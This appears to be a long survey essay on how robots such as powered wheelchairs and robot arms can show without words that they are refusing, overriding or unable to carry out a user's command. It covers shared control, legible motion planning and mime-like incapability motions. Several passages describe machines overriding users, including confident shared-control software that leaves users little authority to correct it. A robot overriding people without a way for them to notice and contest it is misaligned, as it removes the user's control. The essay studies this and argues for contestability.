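# How a robot can show, without words, that it is refusing or overriding a command

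## What a wordless refusal has to convey

Robots and partly automated vehicles sometimes refuse or change their users' commands. A powered wheelchair may slow down before a step, a car may hold its lane against the driver's steering, and a guide robot may stand still at a kerb after its owner has told it to go. Researchers in human-robot interaction have written a good deal about how a robot should put an objection into words. But many of these machines have no time or no means to use words, so they must rely on movement, force, touch, light and simple sounds to show the user that they are refusing or changing a command, and why.

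A powered wheelchair may slow to a crawl halfway across a room even though its user is pushing the joystick all the way forward. The battery may be nearly flat, a motor may have failed, or the front wheels may have run into something low that she cannot see past her knees. The chair may also be working properly, with its control software slowing it on purpose because the sensors detect people nearby. These causes can feel much the same from the seat, but each calls for a different response from the user.

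### Refusal, override, resistance and incapability

A machine refuses a command when it has received the command and could carry it out, but does not. For example, a wheelchair refuses when it stays still at the top of a staircase even though its battery is full and its motors work. The woman using it can look for the danger and accept the stop, or she can dispute it and insist.

In an override, the machine still acts but replaces or alters her command. For example, she steers straight ahead and the chair curves left around a table. Because she is still moving, she may not notice the change. She has to compare where she is going with where she meant to go and, if she minds the difference, take back the steering. The crawl across the room, if it is deliberate, overrides her speed, and it becomes a refusal if the chair stops.

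Resistance is a physical force or delay that the machine uses to oppose a command without fully blocking it. For example, a joystick may stiffen as the user nears a wall. The user can still push through, and pushing harder serves as a reply to the machine.

A robot is incapable when it cannot do what the user asks. If a robotic wheelchair's battery is flat, insisting is useless, and the user needs a charger or a helper. An obstacle can lead to either incapability or refusal. A wheelchair whose wheels are jammed against a table leg cannot go forward, whereas one whose sensors detect a table leg a metre ahead could still move but has grounds to refuse.

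### The four questions

Contesting the machine's resistance means insisting, correcting the machine, overpowering it or switching it off. Whether a person can do this depends on whether they notice the resistance, see that it is deliberate, can tell the reason for it and have a way to push back.

Users can object to an override only if they notice it. If it is so gentle that they mistake it for their own driving, they won't oppose it even when it is wrong.

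Someone who notices a stop but mistakes it for a fault will try the wrong remedy. The woman restarts the chair or calls the repair service, and the next day it slows down at the same spot. The opposite mistake is worse, because a driver who thinks a failing motor is a deliberate safety response may keep driving.

Unless the user knows why the chair has slowed, she can't tell whether she should object, and can only obey or overrule it blindly. She can reasonably overrule it if it has slowed for a glass door that is actually open, but she should be glad it slowed if there is a toddler behind the sofa.

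The fourth question is easy to forget because much research treats the problem as one of understanding alone. *System Transparency in Shared Autonomy*, a review of how people understand what semi-automatic systems do, reports that one of the most common meanings of transparency is an understanding of what the system is doing, why, and what it will do next. A wheelchair could meet that definition in full and still leave its driver stuck in the doorway.

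### Why speech may not serve

A robot's actions are harder to predict when it signals without words. In *Do Robots Need Body Language?*, Cohen, Bharath and colleagues (2026) showed 210 people short videos of Spot, Boston Dynamics' four-legged robot, and asked what it would do next, such as turn left or let a pedestrian go ahead. With no signal, about 14% of the answers were right. Body movements such as leaning or crouching raised the figure to 44%, lights to 58%, a spoken phrase to 82% and written text to 88%. The higher scores for words are unsurprising, since phrases such as "turning left" nearly state the answer, but being able to state it is the advantage of language.

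The most obvious reason for a robot to refuse without words is that speech is slow. A spoken sentence takes a second or two, and a wheelchair near the edge of a stair or a car drifting out of its lane may not have that long. *A Survey of Nonverbal Signaling Methods for Non-Humanoid Robots* (Cha, Kim and colleagues, 2018) also points out that noise drowns out speech, that speech disturbs people in schools and hospitals, and that it is a wordy way to report something as simple as a low battery.

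A deaf user cannot hear a spoken warning, and a blind user cannot read a text display. A person who does not speak may understand a spoken refusal but be unable to reply in speech, so a robot that communicates only in words fails them on the fourth question. *Communication through movement*, a paper on robot arms that people both push and feel, points out that systems relying on sight and hearing are less effective in extreme environments and for people with certain disabilities. It proposes letting users move the robot's arm to give input and feel the arm move in return, so that a visually impaired person can keep hold of one thing instead of searching the robot for buttons.

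That idea suits wheelchairs and cars especially well, because the user's hand is already on the control. The user feels a force on the joystick with the same hand they will use to respond.

### The wordless channels

Cha and colleagues describe signalling as a chain in which the robot encodes information, noise may distort it on the way, and the person decodes it and reacts. Robots without a human shape have few, simple channels for signalling, so it is hard for them to produce many signals that people can recognise and tell apart. Their survey covers gaze, gesture, motion, sound, visual displays and lights, but has no separate section on touch.

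Urakami and Seaborn (2022), in *Nonverbal cues in human-robot interaction*, stress that people may find meaning in a robot's shape, motor noise or lack of movement, whether or not its designers intended any, and that the same cue can be interpreted in several ways. This makes a refusal harder to convey, because people can mistake a pause caused by slow computing for reluctance, or the reverse.

Motion needs no extra hardware, and people can see it from many sides. Engineers can also plan it to be legible, meaning that an observer quickly and confidently infers the robot's goal. Cohen and colleagues had not tuned their movements in this way. People who saw body movements were right three times as often as people who saw no signal, yet they were slightly less confident (about 4.2 against 4.7 on a seven-point scale). They were also predicting turns and stops, which is very different from recognizing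 that a robot is declining an order.

Gestures such as shaking the head imitate human habits, so the robot needs suitable body parts and the viewer needs to share those habits. Urakami and Seaborn advise against gestures with a fixed, word-like meaning in most cases, because they vary between cultures and generations. Gestures may also depend on speech more than their designers expect. In *Legible and Intuitive Multi-modal Robot State and Intent Communication* (2026), Schreiter, Rüppel and colleagues mounted NAO, a small humanoid robot, on a wheeled base and had it look and point at an object in its path while asking aloud for help. Of the people who saw this, 54% gave the expected answer, that the robot was reporting an error. Without the speech, 28% did, and some people thought the robot merely wanted attention. A plain red light on the base got the expected answer from 77%.

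That last number overstates how well people understood the light, because the list of possible answers didn't include a blocked path. The robot pulsed red once a second for an internal error and gave nearly the same signal for an obstacle, so nobody could have shown that they could tell the two apart.

Other robots have the same problem. Riener, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Robot Communication*, reviewed ten studies, selected from 3,388 search results, of how robots use lights to show their operating state. To signal an error, a blocked path or unwillingness to interact, robots relied mainly on red light, which often blinked or pulsed and tended to do so fast. These three states are close to the explanations that the woman in the wheelchair has to choose between. None of the ten studies tested whether people could tell the overlapping states apart. Light catches the eye and is visible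 from a distance, so it works well enough for getting the attention of people who can see it. But about 8% of white men have trouble telling red from green, and red has more positive associations in Chinese culture.

Online studies may also overestimate how well people understand a robot in person. Schreiter and colleagues ran their comparison in an online survey and with visitors at a museum in Munich. The share of correct interpretations was 0.65 online and 0.35 in the museum, and the drop was larger for the lights than for the humanoid's mix of speech and gesture. The museum visitors had come to watch the robot, in an area the researchers had screened off from distractions, so they could give it more attention than a wheelchair user in a busy corridor could.

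Simple sounds reach a person who is looking elsewhere. Both simple sounds and simple lights can convey urgency, but *Seeing Thru Walls* (2021), a paper on showing robots in augmented reality, notes that they leave out direction. A beep alerts the person that something has happened but gives almost no information about what it is.

Vibration is a haptic channel, meaning one that a person feels through touch. *HapticCap* (2025), a dataset of how people describe vibrations, calls it the most accessible form of haptics. Designers can vary its strength and frequency over time, and one existing library holds 120 different patterns. Working devices can use far fewer. *Efficient and Trustworthy Social Navigation Via Explicit and Implicit Robot-Human Communication* (Che, Okamura and Sadigh, 2018) describes a bracelet from earlier research with exactly three messages: slow down, turn left and turn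 right. A wearer can learn these three signals, but they only give instructions, without reasons.

Of the available channels, force lets the person answer most directly, because they can push back through the same contact. A common way to produce it is impedance control, in which the machine measures how the person moves a control and returns the force that a spring or damper between them would produce. Kalinowska, Pilarski and Murphey (2022) argue in *Embodied Communication* that this lets the person and the machine negotiate the immediate movement but not coordinate at the level of the task. For example, a robot can stiffen a joystick to oppose going forward, but it cannot use that stiffness to suggest going through another door.

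Kalinowska and colleagues also distinguish two kinds of communication, following the linguist Thom Scott-Phillips. The first, like Morse code, relies on fixed pairs of signal and meaning, so it fails with anyone who doesn't know the code. In the second, which includes human conversation, people express intentions and recognise them in each other, so almost any behaviour can carry a message. They judge that human-machine communication at best approaches the first kind. The three-buzz bracelet certainly belongs there. A joystick that stiffens only when pushed towards the wall might do a little better, because the direction of the force hints at its cause, but the driver still has to guess whether that cause is the wall, the speed or a worn-out spring.

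### Shared control

In many of these machines the person never hands over a complete order for the machine to accept or reject. Person and machine steer the same device at the same time, an arrangement that engineers call shared control. One common form is blending, in which the device's motion is a weighted mix of the two commands:

motion = (1 − α) × person's command + α × machine's command

The weight α ranges from 0, where the person has full control, to 1, where the machine does. Suppose that the woman's joystick asks for 1 metre per second, the software prefers 0.2, and α is 0.75. The chair then moves at 0.4 metres per second. The joystick itself doesn't change, so the chair's movement is her only sign that the software has intervened. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) warns that users often lose control authority in such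 systems when the robot is very confident that it has predicted their intention. It also describes a stricter alternative, in which the software replaces the person's command only when that command would lead to an unsafe state. In haptic shared control, both parties apply force to the same steering wheel, stick or pedal, whose position controls the device, and the person can feel the disagreement through it.

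### When a machine ought to refuse

Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues (2026) argue in *Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* that machines must sometimes refuse their users, since a machine that always obeys may be unsafe and is not very useful. They note that a disobedient machine is easy to build, because it can ignore every request, but that a responsible one has to determine when to consider refusing, give reasons that justify the refusal, and let people overrule it in at least some cases, because machines are sometimes wrong.

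In 2014, Alexandra Coman and Héctor Muñoz-Avila defined a "rebel agent" as one that may refuse a goal or plan that it judges to conflict with its own motivation. Slavkovik and colleagues consider only commands that a user has explicitly given, and they drop the requirement that the reason lie in the machine's motives. That fits physical machines better. For example, a robot guide dog needs no motive of its own to stay put at a green light because a driver is running the red one. Its refusal is intelligent disobedience, which means declining a command in order to serve the purpose or safety of the person who gave it.

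Their proposed machine checks a request in a fixed order: whether it is feasible, whether it is safe, whether it breaks a legal, ethical or social norm, and whether it is efficient. Whether users can overrule a refusal depends on which check the request fails. They cannot overrule the refusal of an impossible request, and should not overrule a refusal that protects other people nearby. They may overrule one based on a norm or on their own safety. In an emergency, they may also overrule one based only on damage to the machine or lost efficiency.

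The rule about the user's own safety conflicts with an earlier passage in the same paper. That passage lists the guide robot at the crossing among the cases in which the human should have no choice, because obeying would lead directly to serious harm to the user or someone else. But a blind pedestrian who insists on crossing is mainly risking their own life, so the rule gives the opposite answer. The same problem arises when a wheelchair stops at the top of a staircase, and someone has to resolve it before designers can decide how hard the joystick should push back.

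Slavkovik and colleagues also want two lines of communication. The machine uses one to justify itself, with a safety analysis if the reason is safety. The user uses the other to show that they have the authority to overrule the machine and to consent to take on the liability. If the dispute is over a norm, the two hold a structured dialogue. This is a position paper without an experiment, and its scheme relies heavily on language. A hard shove on a joystick can count as insisting, but it is poor evidence that the person knows what they are overruling, let alone that they accept liability for it.

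Experimental research also tends to focus on verbal refusal. *When Robots Say No* (Kuzmenko and Shvai, 2025) introduces a simulated test environment, the Empathic Ethical Disobedience Gym, in which software learns by trial and reward when to refuse risky commands. At each step, the software can comply, refuse plainly, refuse with an explanation, refuse with an empathetic explanation, refuse with an explanation and a safer alternative, ask for clarification, or propose an alternative without refusing. All of these except complying are verbal replies. The earlier studies the paper builds on also deal largely with wording, such as tactful phrasing and rebukes that assign blame.

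In Kuzmenko and Shvai's simulation, when the software could no longer ask for clarification or suggest alternatives, the share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. A 0-to-1 score for how well its refusals matched the cases that warranted refusal fell from 0.81 to 0.46. A wheelchair that can only slow down or stop can't clarify or suggest alternatives either, unless its designers find a physical equivalent.

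To see how people judge refusals, the researchers also gave 54 participants, most of them young and living in Ukraine, ten short written scenes. In one, a supervisor tells a robot to lift a crate heavier than its rated load. Participants rated their trust in robots that complied at an average of 2.84 out of 7, compared with 6.11 for robots that refused with empathy and 6.20 for robots that refused and offered a safer way, such as fetching a dolly for the crate. The gap is large, but every request was clearly risky, so obedience was bound to look bad, and every refusal included a reason. No participant rated a robot that refused a harmless request by mistake, or one that stopped and left the person to work out why.

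## Reaching motions that reveal the robot's goal

Someone at a kitchen table tells a robot arm to fetch the glass on the left. The arm's software detects a crack in the glass and sends the hand to a plastic cup on the right instead. The person can object to this override most easily while the hand is still moving. But the glass and the cup are close together, so for much of a direct reach the person can't tell which one the hand is heading for.

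Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa (2013), in *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion*, gave roboticists the terms for this problem. Legible motion lets an observer quickly infer the robot's goal from its movement, while predictable motion matches what an observer who already knows the goal would expect. Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, compare this to handwriting. People try to write legibly when someone else has to read it, but in a diary they write in their usual hand, as anyone opening it would expect.

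If the cup stood alone on the table, a straight reach would be predictable and legible. With the glass beside it, people still expect a straight reach, but that motion leaves them unsure of the goal for longer. The robot can make its goal clear sooner by swinging its hand out to the right, away from the glass, although people would not expect that path.

### How the software estimates what an observer believes

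Dragan and Srinivasa borrow an idea from psychology, that people expect others to pursue their goals efficiently. They measure efficiency with a cost function C, which gives more efficient paths lower numbers. A whole path ξ has cost C[ξ] and predictability score exp(−C[ξ]). The score is 1 when the cost is 0 and falls quickly towards 0 as the cost grows, so the path with the lowest cost is the most predictable.

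To plan a legible path, the software also has to estimate what someone watching believes while the hand is still moving. Suppose the hand has gone from its start S to a point Q. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a goal G is proportional to how plausible G was beforehand, multiplied by how likely the observed movement would be if the robot were heading for G. Dragan and Srinivasa take that likelihood to be the share of all paths from S to G that begin with the observed piece, with costlier paths counting for exponentially less. Nobody can add up every possible path, so they approximate each sum by using only the cheapest path in it. The result is:

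P(G | path so far) = (1/Z) × P(G) × exp(−C[path so far] − V_G(Q)) / exp(−V_G(S))

P(G) is the prior, the probability the observer gave G before the hand moved. C[path so far] is the cost of the movement from S to Q. V_G(Q) is the lowest cost of getting from Q to G, and V_G(S) is the lowest cost of getting to G from the starting point S. Z makes the probabilities of all the goals add up to 1. A goal becomes less probable when the path so far would be a wasteful way to reach it.

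The legibility score averages the probability of the robot's true goal, G*, over the whole movement:

legibility(ξ) = ∫ P(G* | path up to time t) f(t) dt / ∫ f(t) dt

The weight f(t) is larger for earlier moments. A typical choice is T − t, where T is the total duration. The score runs from 0 to 1, and a path scores well if it makes the goal clear early.

The planning software starts with the most predictable path and changes it in small steps that raise the score, which makes the path bulge away from the other object. In her doctoral thesis, *Legible Robot Motion Planning*, Dragan points out that exaggeration is a classic principle of Disney animation, though nobody had programmed it into the robot.

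With two goals and the cost function Dragan and Srinivasa use, a wider swing always raises the score a little more, so the path could become absurdly long. They therefore require C[ξ] ≤ β, where β is the path's maximum allowed cost. They call the set of permitted paths a trust region because they trust their model of the observer only inside it.

### The glass and the cup in numbers

Let the hand start at (0,0), with the glass at (−3,4) and the cup at (3,4). Both are 5 units away. Take the length of the path as its cost, and suppose that the person at first thinks the two objects equally likely. (The experiments below use a cost based on squared speed, but length makes the arithmetic easier.)

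After travelling 2.24 units straight towards the cup, the hand is 2.76 units from the cup and 4.87 from the glass. Continuing to the cup would make the whole path 5 units long, the shortest possible. Turning to the glass instead would make it 7.11 units long, which is 2.11 longer than the direct path to the glass. Since exp(−2.11) is about 0.12, the cup's probability is 1 / (1 + 0.12), or about 0.89.

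Suppose the hand travels the same distance sideways, to (2.24,0). It is then 4.07 units from the cup and 6.59 from the glass. This detour adds 1.31 units to the path to the cup but 3.83 to the path to the glass, so the cup's probability is about 0.93. The drawback is that the path to the cup grows from 5 units to about 6.3.

That is a gain of four percentage points for a path about 26% longer. The advantage is larger earlier in the motion. After one unit of travel, the probability that the cup is the goal is about 0.77 on the sideways path and 0.69 on the straight one. Setting β to 6 would rule out this sideways path, and the hand could go only about 1.8 units to the side before it had to head straight for the cup.

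### What people guessed

Dragan and Srinivasa tested the distinction with videos in which a character reaches for one of two objects close together. They recruited 432 people online and used three characters: a simulated dot, a two-armed robot called HERB, and a human whose head they cropped out so that gaze would not reveal the goal. Each character had a predictable path and a more legible one.

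Some participants stopped the video as soon as they thought they knew the goal. A wrong answer scored 0, and a right answer scored more the earlier it came. The average score was 6.75 for the legible paths and 5.73 for the predictable ones, while stopping at random and guessing would have earned about 2.5. Legible motion helped, but the choice of path accounted for only about 2% of the variation in scores.

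The other participants drew the path they expected, watched the video, and rated from 1 to 7 how well the two matched. On average they rated the predictable path 0.8 points higher. HERB was the exception, since its legible path matched people's expectations at least as well as its predictable one did. (Dragan and Srinivasa count the human character as fitting the theory, but the p-value they print for it, 0.28, would not support that and may be a misprint.)

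To find out why HERB was different, they asked five more people how they expected it to reach, and got five different answers. One person thought its big hand would knock over the other object unless it reached from the right. Another expected it to move one joint at a time, and a third thought it would push against the other object for support. The cost C is meant to represent what the observer considers efficient, but no single C would have suited all five. This is a serious problem for a robot that overrides a command, because a detour that one user takes as a signal may look to another like the way the robot always moves.

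### How much exaggeration confuses people

In a second experiment, Dragan and Srinivasa varied β to see how far a robot can exaggerate its motion before people lose track of its goal. They made seven paths for the dot, ranging from the most predictable path to one with β at 320, and collected 297 usable answers from 320 recruits. Legibility scores rose until β reached 40 and then levelled off. The scores did not fall significantly at higher values, although the researchers had expected them to.

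The timing of the answers suggested a reason. With very exaggerated paths, people either answered almost at once or waited until the dot had nearly reached its goal, so the scores did not capture what they thought in between. In a follow-up, 90 people saw only the first half of a path before guessing the goal. They guessed more accurately and felt more confident with β at 40 than with the straight path or with β at 320. At 320, they were also much more inclined to believe the dot was heading for neither object. The formula cannot represent that belief because it divides all the probability between the listed objects.

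Both experiments used videos of a character that had no orders to follow. For her thesis, Dragan also had people work next to a real robot on a shared physical task. Legible motion led to more efficient and fluent teamwork than predictable motion did, and people trusted the robot more. The difference was smaller than the one between predictable motion and motion planned with no observer in mind. The robot was cooperating, so we cannot tell from this study how people respond when a clear movement reveals something they did not ask for.

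### Refusal is missing from the list of goals

If the arm fetches the cup instead of the glass, the model can infer this because the cup is one of the listed goals. Refusing to fetch anything is not on the list, so the model cannot identify a refusal. While the arm stays still, its path has no length and favors neither object, so the model keeps the probability of each at 0.5.

*A Unifying Bayesian Formulation of Measures of Interpretability in Human-AI Interaction* (Sreedharan, Kulkarni and colleagues, 2021) points out that earlier work on legibility assumed that the observer had thought of everything the robot might be doing. In the paper's example, a supervisor thinks that an office robot is delivering either coffee or mail. To show that it is delivering coffee, the robot may take a very roundabout route, as long as that route is even less likely for mail. A real supervisor would wonder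 whether something had gone wrong.

To fix this, they add a hypothesis that the robot is doing none of the expected things. This hypothesis starts with a low probability and assigns equal probability to every possible behaviour, so it becomes more probable when the robot does something that fits no known goal. Motion that people cannot explain is therefore also illegible.

The table shows this remedy applied to the kitchen example, with invented numbers. The observer starts by assigning a probability of 0.45 to each object and 0.10 to "neither". If an object is the goal, a perfectly efficient movement towards it has a likelihood of 1, and more wasteful movements have lower likelihoods. If the goal is "neither", every movement has a likelihood of 0.1.

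| Path so far | Cup, if only the two objects are possible | Cup, if "neither" is also possible | "Neither" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.24 units straight towards the cup | 0.89 | 0.87 | 0.02 |
| 2.24 units sideways | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.07 |
| 5 units sideways | 0.99 | 0.34 | 0.66 |

When the model includes "neither" as a possible goal, the modest detour loses its small advantage over the straight path. For the long detour, which takes the hand well past the cup, the two-object model gives the cup a probability close to 1, while the model with the third option assigns most of the probability to "neither". People in the follow-up experiment reported something similar about the most exaggerated path.

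"Neither" does not establish refusal, because it also covers a fault or a task that the person has forgotten about. To include refusal, designers would have to add it as a separate hypothesis, with its own prior and a model of how a refusing arm moves. They would also need a hypothesis for a breakdown, because people would expect a broken arm to stand still.

A second invented example shows that waiting can tell an observer that a robot has stopped, but not whether it stopped deliberately. Suppose the observer initially assigns a probability of 0.90 to fetching an object, 0.05 to refusal and 0.05 to a breakdown, and that an arm about to fetch something is still motionless after t seconds with probability exp(−t). After three seconds without movement, the probability of fetching has dropped to about 0.31, while refusal and breakdown have risen to about 0.35 each. After ten seconds, refusal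 and breakdown are each at almost exactly 0.5, and they remain equal however long the observer waits.

To show that it is refusing rather than broken, the arm has to do something that a refusing arm would probably do and a broken one would not, such as moving smoothly back from the glass. Dragan and Srinivasa's formula could cover such a movement. They note that an outcome can take the place of a goal in the formula, and they have used it that way for pointing gestures. But they could work out what pointing looks like from the object's position, which refusal does not have. Designers would first have to find out what movements people expect from a robot that is hesitating, declining or unable to act. *ELEGNT* (2025), a design study of a lamp-like robot, instead proposes that the lamp shake its "head" to express disagreement, which a viewer can understand only by knowing the human gesture.

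Neither kind of movement shows the robot's reason. When the arm swings towards the cup, the person can see which object it is going for, and they may work out why if they can see the crack. If they can't, they may think that the arm misheard the command or mistook one object for the other.

### Whether the person can see the exaggeration

The basic formula also assumes that the observer sees the hand's exact position at every moment. In *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa point out that a swing to the right is obvious from across the table but barely visible to someone sitting beside the robot. One of their examples is a wheelchair user with a robot arm mounted on the chair, who can't move to a better viewpoint.

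They solve this by projecting the path and the goals onto the flat image that the observer sees and applying the same mathematics there. From the side, the farther of two bottles appears higher in the image, so the arm exaggerates its motion upwards instead of to the right. They also plan the path so that the arm exaggerates only where the observer can see it and moves straight where something blocks the view.

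In online tests with a simulated arm, people guessed the goal correctly 44% of the time when the path was planned for their viewpoint, and 20% of the time when it was planned without regard to viewpoint. Both figures are poor, because the scenes the researchers illustrate have two objects, so random guessing would be right 50% of the time. The researchers conclude that the arm alone may not be enough from some angles, and suggest moving the robot's head and torso as well. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (2026) addresses the related problem of several observers with limited views, which would arise if a carer and a wheelchair user were watching the same arm.

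Wallkotter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022), in *A new approach to evaluating legibility*, tested how well such formulas predict what people guess. They showed 640 online participants clips of a real robot arm reaching for one of three objects, cut off at various points, and compared the guesses with the scores from ten methods. Most correlations were around 0.5. In a second test, 102 people watched two simulated reaches from one of three angles. Dragan's score was higher for the straight path, although people understood the other one better. The second test used only two paths, and the researchers had not tuned any of the methods to their scenes. Still, designers should not take a high score as proof that users will understand.

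### Whether people exaggerate in this way

Robot users might recognise an exaggerated reach from everyday life if people also swing their arms out to show each other which object they want. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) asked 14 people to reach for one of two bottles, both with nobody paying attention and for an observer to whom they had to make their choice clear by movement alone. Half the participants started with the observer. Participants exaggerated little, except in some arrangements where one bottle partly blocked the other. With the observer, they took about 750 milliseconds over the movement instead of 650 and opened their hand fully at an earlier point in the reach. Many also changed their grip, for instance by taking the farther bottle from above. In the pilot study, two participants who already knew about the research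 did exaggerate, much as Dragan's robots do.

The researchers then gave these cues to a simulated robot arm and had 30 people guess its target from videos. They scored each guess by the fraction of the video the person had needed, counting wrong guesses as the full length, so lower was better. A plain reach scored 0.53. Exaggeration alone was worse, at 0.63, while slower movement combined with a changed grip scored 0.46 and all four cues together scored 0.44. Kebüde and colleagues suspect the flat screen was partly to blame, since all the videos had a single viewpoint and gave little sense of depth.

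Other experiments have found that people exaggerate their movements. *Joint Action*, a review of how people coordinate with each other, describes tasks in which a "leader" knows the target and a "follower" has to work it out by watching the leader. Leaders lifted their hands higher than necessary, and when grasping they exaggerated the height of the wrist and the opening of the hand. Followers needed this information to act, whereas Kebüde's observer only watched. People seem to exaggerate when someone depends on it, and they do so in other ways besides swinging to the side. A robot arm may therefore be able to make its target clear by changing its grip or timing, without a long detour, though none of these cues shows the person that the arm is going against a command.

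### Choosing what the motion should reveal

The other person may need to know the robot's route more than its goal. Goyal, Stratton and Mavrogiannis (2026), in *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion*, had 45 people walk up and down a hallway while a wheeled robot came towards them. The robot could only be heading for the other end, so people mainly needed to know which side it would pass on. People moved more smoothly and found the encounter less demanding when the robot's motion emphasised the passing side than when it emphasised the destination, particularly if the robot kept updating its choice of side.

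A person whose command the robot has refused is in a similar position. They need to know that it refused, and they may not be able to infer this even from a clear path to some other object.

Goyal and colleagues also tested whether legible motion works on people who are not paying full attention. In their formula, a parameter λ stands for inattention, and as λ grows, the observer comes closer to seeing every intention as equally likely. In a second study with 45 people, legible motion still helped distracted walkers move smoothly, but their ratings of the robot did not consistently improve. People in a hallway only need to step aside smoothly, but to dispute an override they have to realise that the robot has changed their command.

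### Body motion compared with lights, text and sound

Designers could also add a light or a spoken phrase to the movement. Cohen and colleagues tested a four-legged robot's signals, including combinations of them, and found that viewers predicted its next action far better from words than from body movements. Leaning or moving a limb to one side meant a turn, while bowing, crouching or sitting meant that the robot would give way. The researchers kept the robot's path the same within each situation and changed only its posture and other signals, so the study does not show how a carefully planned path would compare with lights or words.

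Adding a second signal that agreed with a light, a text or a spoken phrase did not make people's predictions more accurate, but it made people more confident in them. Confidence was highest, at about 6.1 out of 7, when two such signals agreed.

In other videos the signals contradicted each other, as when the text indicated a right turn but the body twisted to the left. People were less confident than when the signals agreed, and their confidence fell more when the body contradicted another signal than when, for example, text contradicted sound. They were still no less confident than people who had seen no signal. Trust was slightly lower, but none of the differences in trust were statistically significant.

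If a robot shows a red refusal light while its hand keeps moving towards a glass, the user may settle on one interpretation and feel reasonably sure of it, rather than treat the contradiction as a reason to check.

### When the person is steering too

*Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied legible motion to a robot arm that the user steers with a joystick. Unlike someone watching a video, the user can respond on seeing the robot's goal. The software, meant to help people with motor impairments, infers which object the user wants and blends its own commands with the user's to move the arm towards it. If two objects lie in nearly the same direction, ordinary assistance does not show which one the software has picked. The method therefore favours movements that would be much more likely if the arm were heading for the inferred object than for the nearest alternative.

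In a simulation with 20 people, the researchers paused each trial halfway and asked participants which of two targets the software had inferred. With ordinary assistance, 54% of the answers were right, hardly better than chance. With legible assistance, 96% were right at a medium setting and 99% at a high one, although some participants found the high setting too assertive. In a second study, 15 people used a real robot arm to reach for one of two boxes 8 centimetres apart. Legible assistance reduced their effort on the stick by 27% but lengthened the average reach from 9.9 to 11.1 seconds.

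Here a user who sees the arm swing towards the wrong box can immediately contest the choice by pushing the stick the other way. But the method also gives the software more control as it becomes more confident and the arm nears the target, and the user's share of the blended command can fall from 60% to 20%. If the software is confidently wrong, its mistake will be easy to see but hard to correct. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that they did not test this case. This case is also the closest to the cracked glass, where the person may recognise the arm's choice early, disagree with it, and find that pushing the stick barely changes where the hand is going.

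## An arm that acts out a task it cannot do

A robot arm can more easily show that it cannot do a task than that it will not, because it can start the task and then act out what is stopping it. In *Expressing Robot Incapability*, Kwon, Huang and Dragan (2018) developed a way to generate such motions automatically. The motions are meant to show viewers what the robot is trying to do, so that they can help, and why it cannot do it, so that they can better judge what else it can do.

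An arm that fails at a task may not show what it was trying to do or why it could not. If a cup is too heavy, the hand closes around it and nothing else happens, which is also how a software crash would look. Some earlier robots repeated the failed action, reaching for the cup, gripping it and backing off each time. Kwon and colleagues instead keep the hand on the cup and move the rest of the arm. The elbow rises as if the robot were trying to lift the cup, then sinks and rises again. This motion is a mime, planned on the assumption that the cup will not move.

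### Planning the mime

The planning software starts from two positions of the hand. One is x_f, where the task fails, and the other is x_d, where the hand would have ended up if the task had worked. For the heavy cup, x_d is straight above x_f. The software then searches for a motion ξ, which here means a sequence of postures of the whole arm, that makes this sum as small as possible:

c(ξ) + (1/λ) × Σ ‖ξ_{t+1} − ξ_t‖²

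The hand has to stay at x_f the whole time, and the robot must not hit anything. The cost c is low when the motion resembles a successful one. The other term adds up the squared changes from each posture to the next, so it penalises jerky motion. A larger λ makes smoothness matter less.

Since the hand can't move, any resemblance has to come from the rest of the robot. Kwon and colleagues compared three versions of c on a simulated PR2, a two-armed robot on wheels. The first rewards the arm for changing its joint angles as it would have in a successful attempt. The second rewards parts such as the elbow and shoulder for each moving through space as that part would have. The third rewards the elbow, shoulder and base for all moving as the hand would have. The table shows what each version produced for the heavy cup and for a shelf that the robot cannot push.

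| What the robot imitates | Heavy cup | Immovable shelf |
|---|---|---|
| The joint angles of a successful attempt | The elbow drops | The robot moves away from the shelf, as if pulling |
| The path each body part would have taken | The motion looks like lifting | The arm swings out to the left |
| The path the hand would have taken | The elbow rises | The body moves towards the shelf |

The first two versions fail because the rest of an arm often moves differently from its hand. In a successful push, the arm straightens and the elbow, which had been sticking out to the right, moves inwards. If the software copies and enlarges that elbow movement, the robot swings left, which does not look like pushing. People recognise a push by the hand going forward, so the third version gives that forward movement to the parts that can still move.

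The software also needs a rule for comparing two movements, and the rule should favour large ones because viewers have to notice them. Suppose a successful lift would raise the hand 20 centimetres, and the elbow can move either 5 centimetres straight up or 25 centimetres at 60 degrees from vertical. The dot product, a standard measure, multiplies the movements' lengths by the cosine of the angle between them. The small movement scores 5 × 20 × 1 = 100 and the large one 25 × 20 × 0.5 = 250, so the software would choose the larger, more sideways movement. Kwon and colleagues raise the cosine to a power, k, so that direction counts for more. With k at 3, the value they used in their experiments, the small movement still scores 100 but the large one drops to 62.5. In their comparison, the plain dot product made the elbow twist towards the middle of the robot during the lift.

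With these choices, the method also produced recognisable motions for opening a locked cabinet, turning a locked door handle and pushing a shelf sideways. Planning takes about half a second if the base stays still and a few seconds if it moves, so a robot could plan its mime after discovering that it cannot do the task.

### Speed and repetition

Kwon and colleagues ran two online studies, with 60 people each, to decide how the arm should perform the motion. In the first, the arm moved into the attempt at a fast, moderate or slow speed and always returned at a moderate speed. People thought the fast attempt showed the goal and the cause best, and 58% ranked it first. The researchers suggest that the faster part of the motion looks like the purposeful part. In the second, people found the goal and the cause clearer when the arm made the attempt three times than when it made it once.

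In the timing study, the researchers told participants beforehand what the robot was trying to do and why it could not, and they used the same questions in the repetition study. The results therefore show which performance people preferred once they knew the robot's goal and why it failed, but not whether speed or repetition helps people understand either.

### What viewers understood

The main study tested that with 120 people, 24 for each of the five tasks. Half watched videos of the new motions. The other half watched videos of a robot repeating its failure, backing away from the point where it got stuck and returning to it, at the same speeds and the same number of times as in the new motions.

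Participants ranked four possible goals. With the new motions, 95% put the right one first, compared with 60% for the repeated failures. The gain was largest for pushing the shelf forwards or sideways, because a hand resting against a shelf gives little indication of the goal. A hand closing around a cup already suggests lifting, so the new motions helped less.

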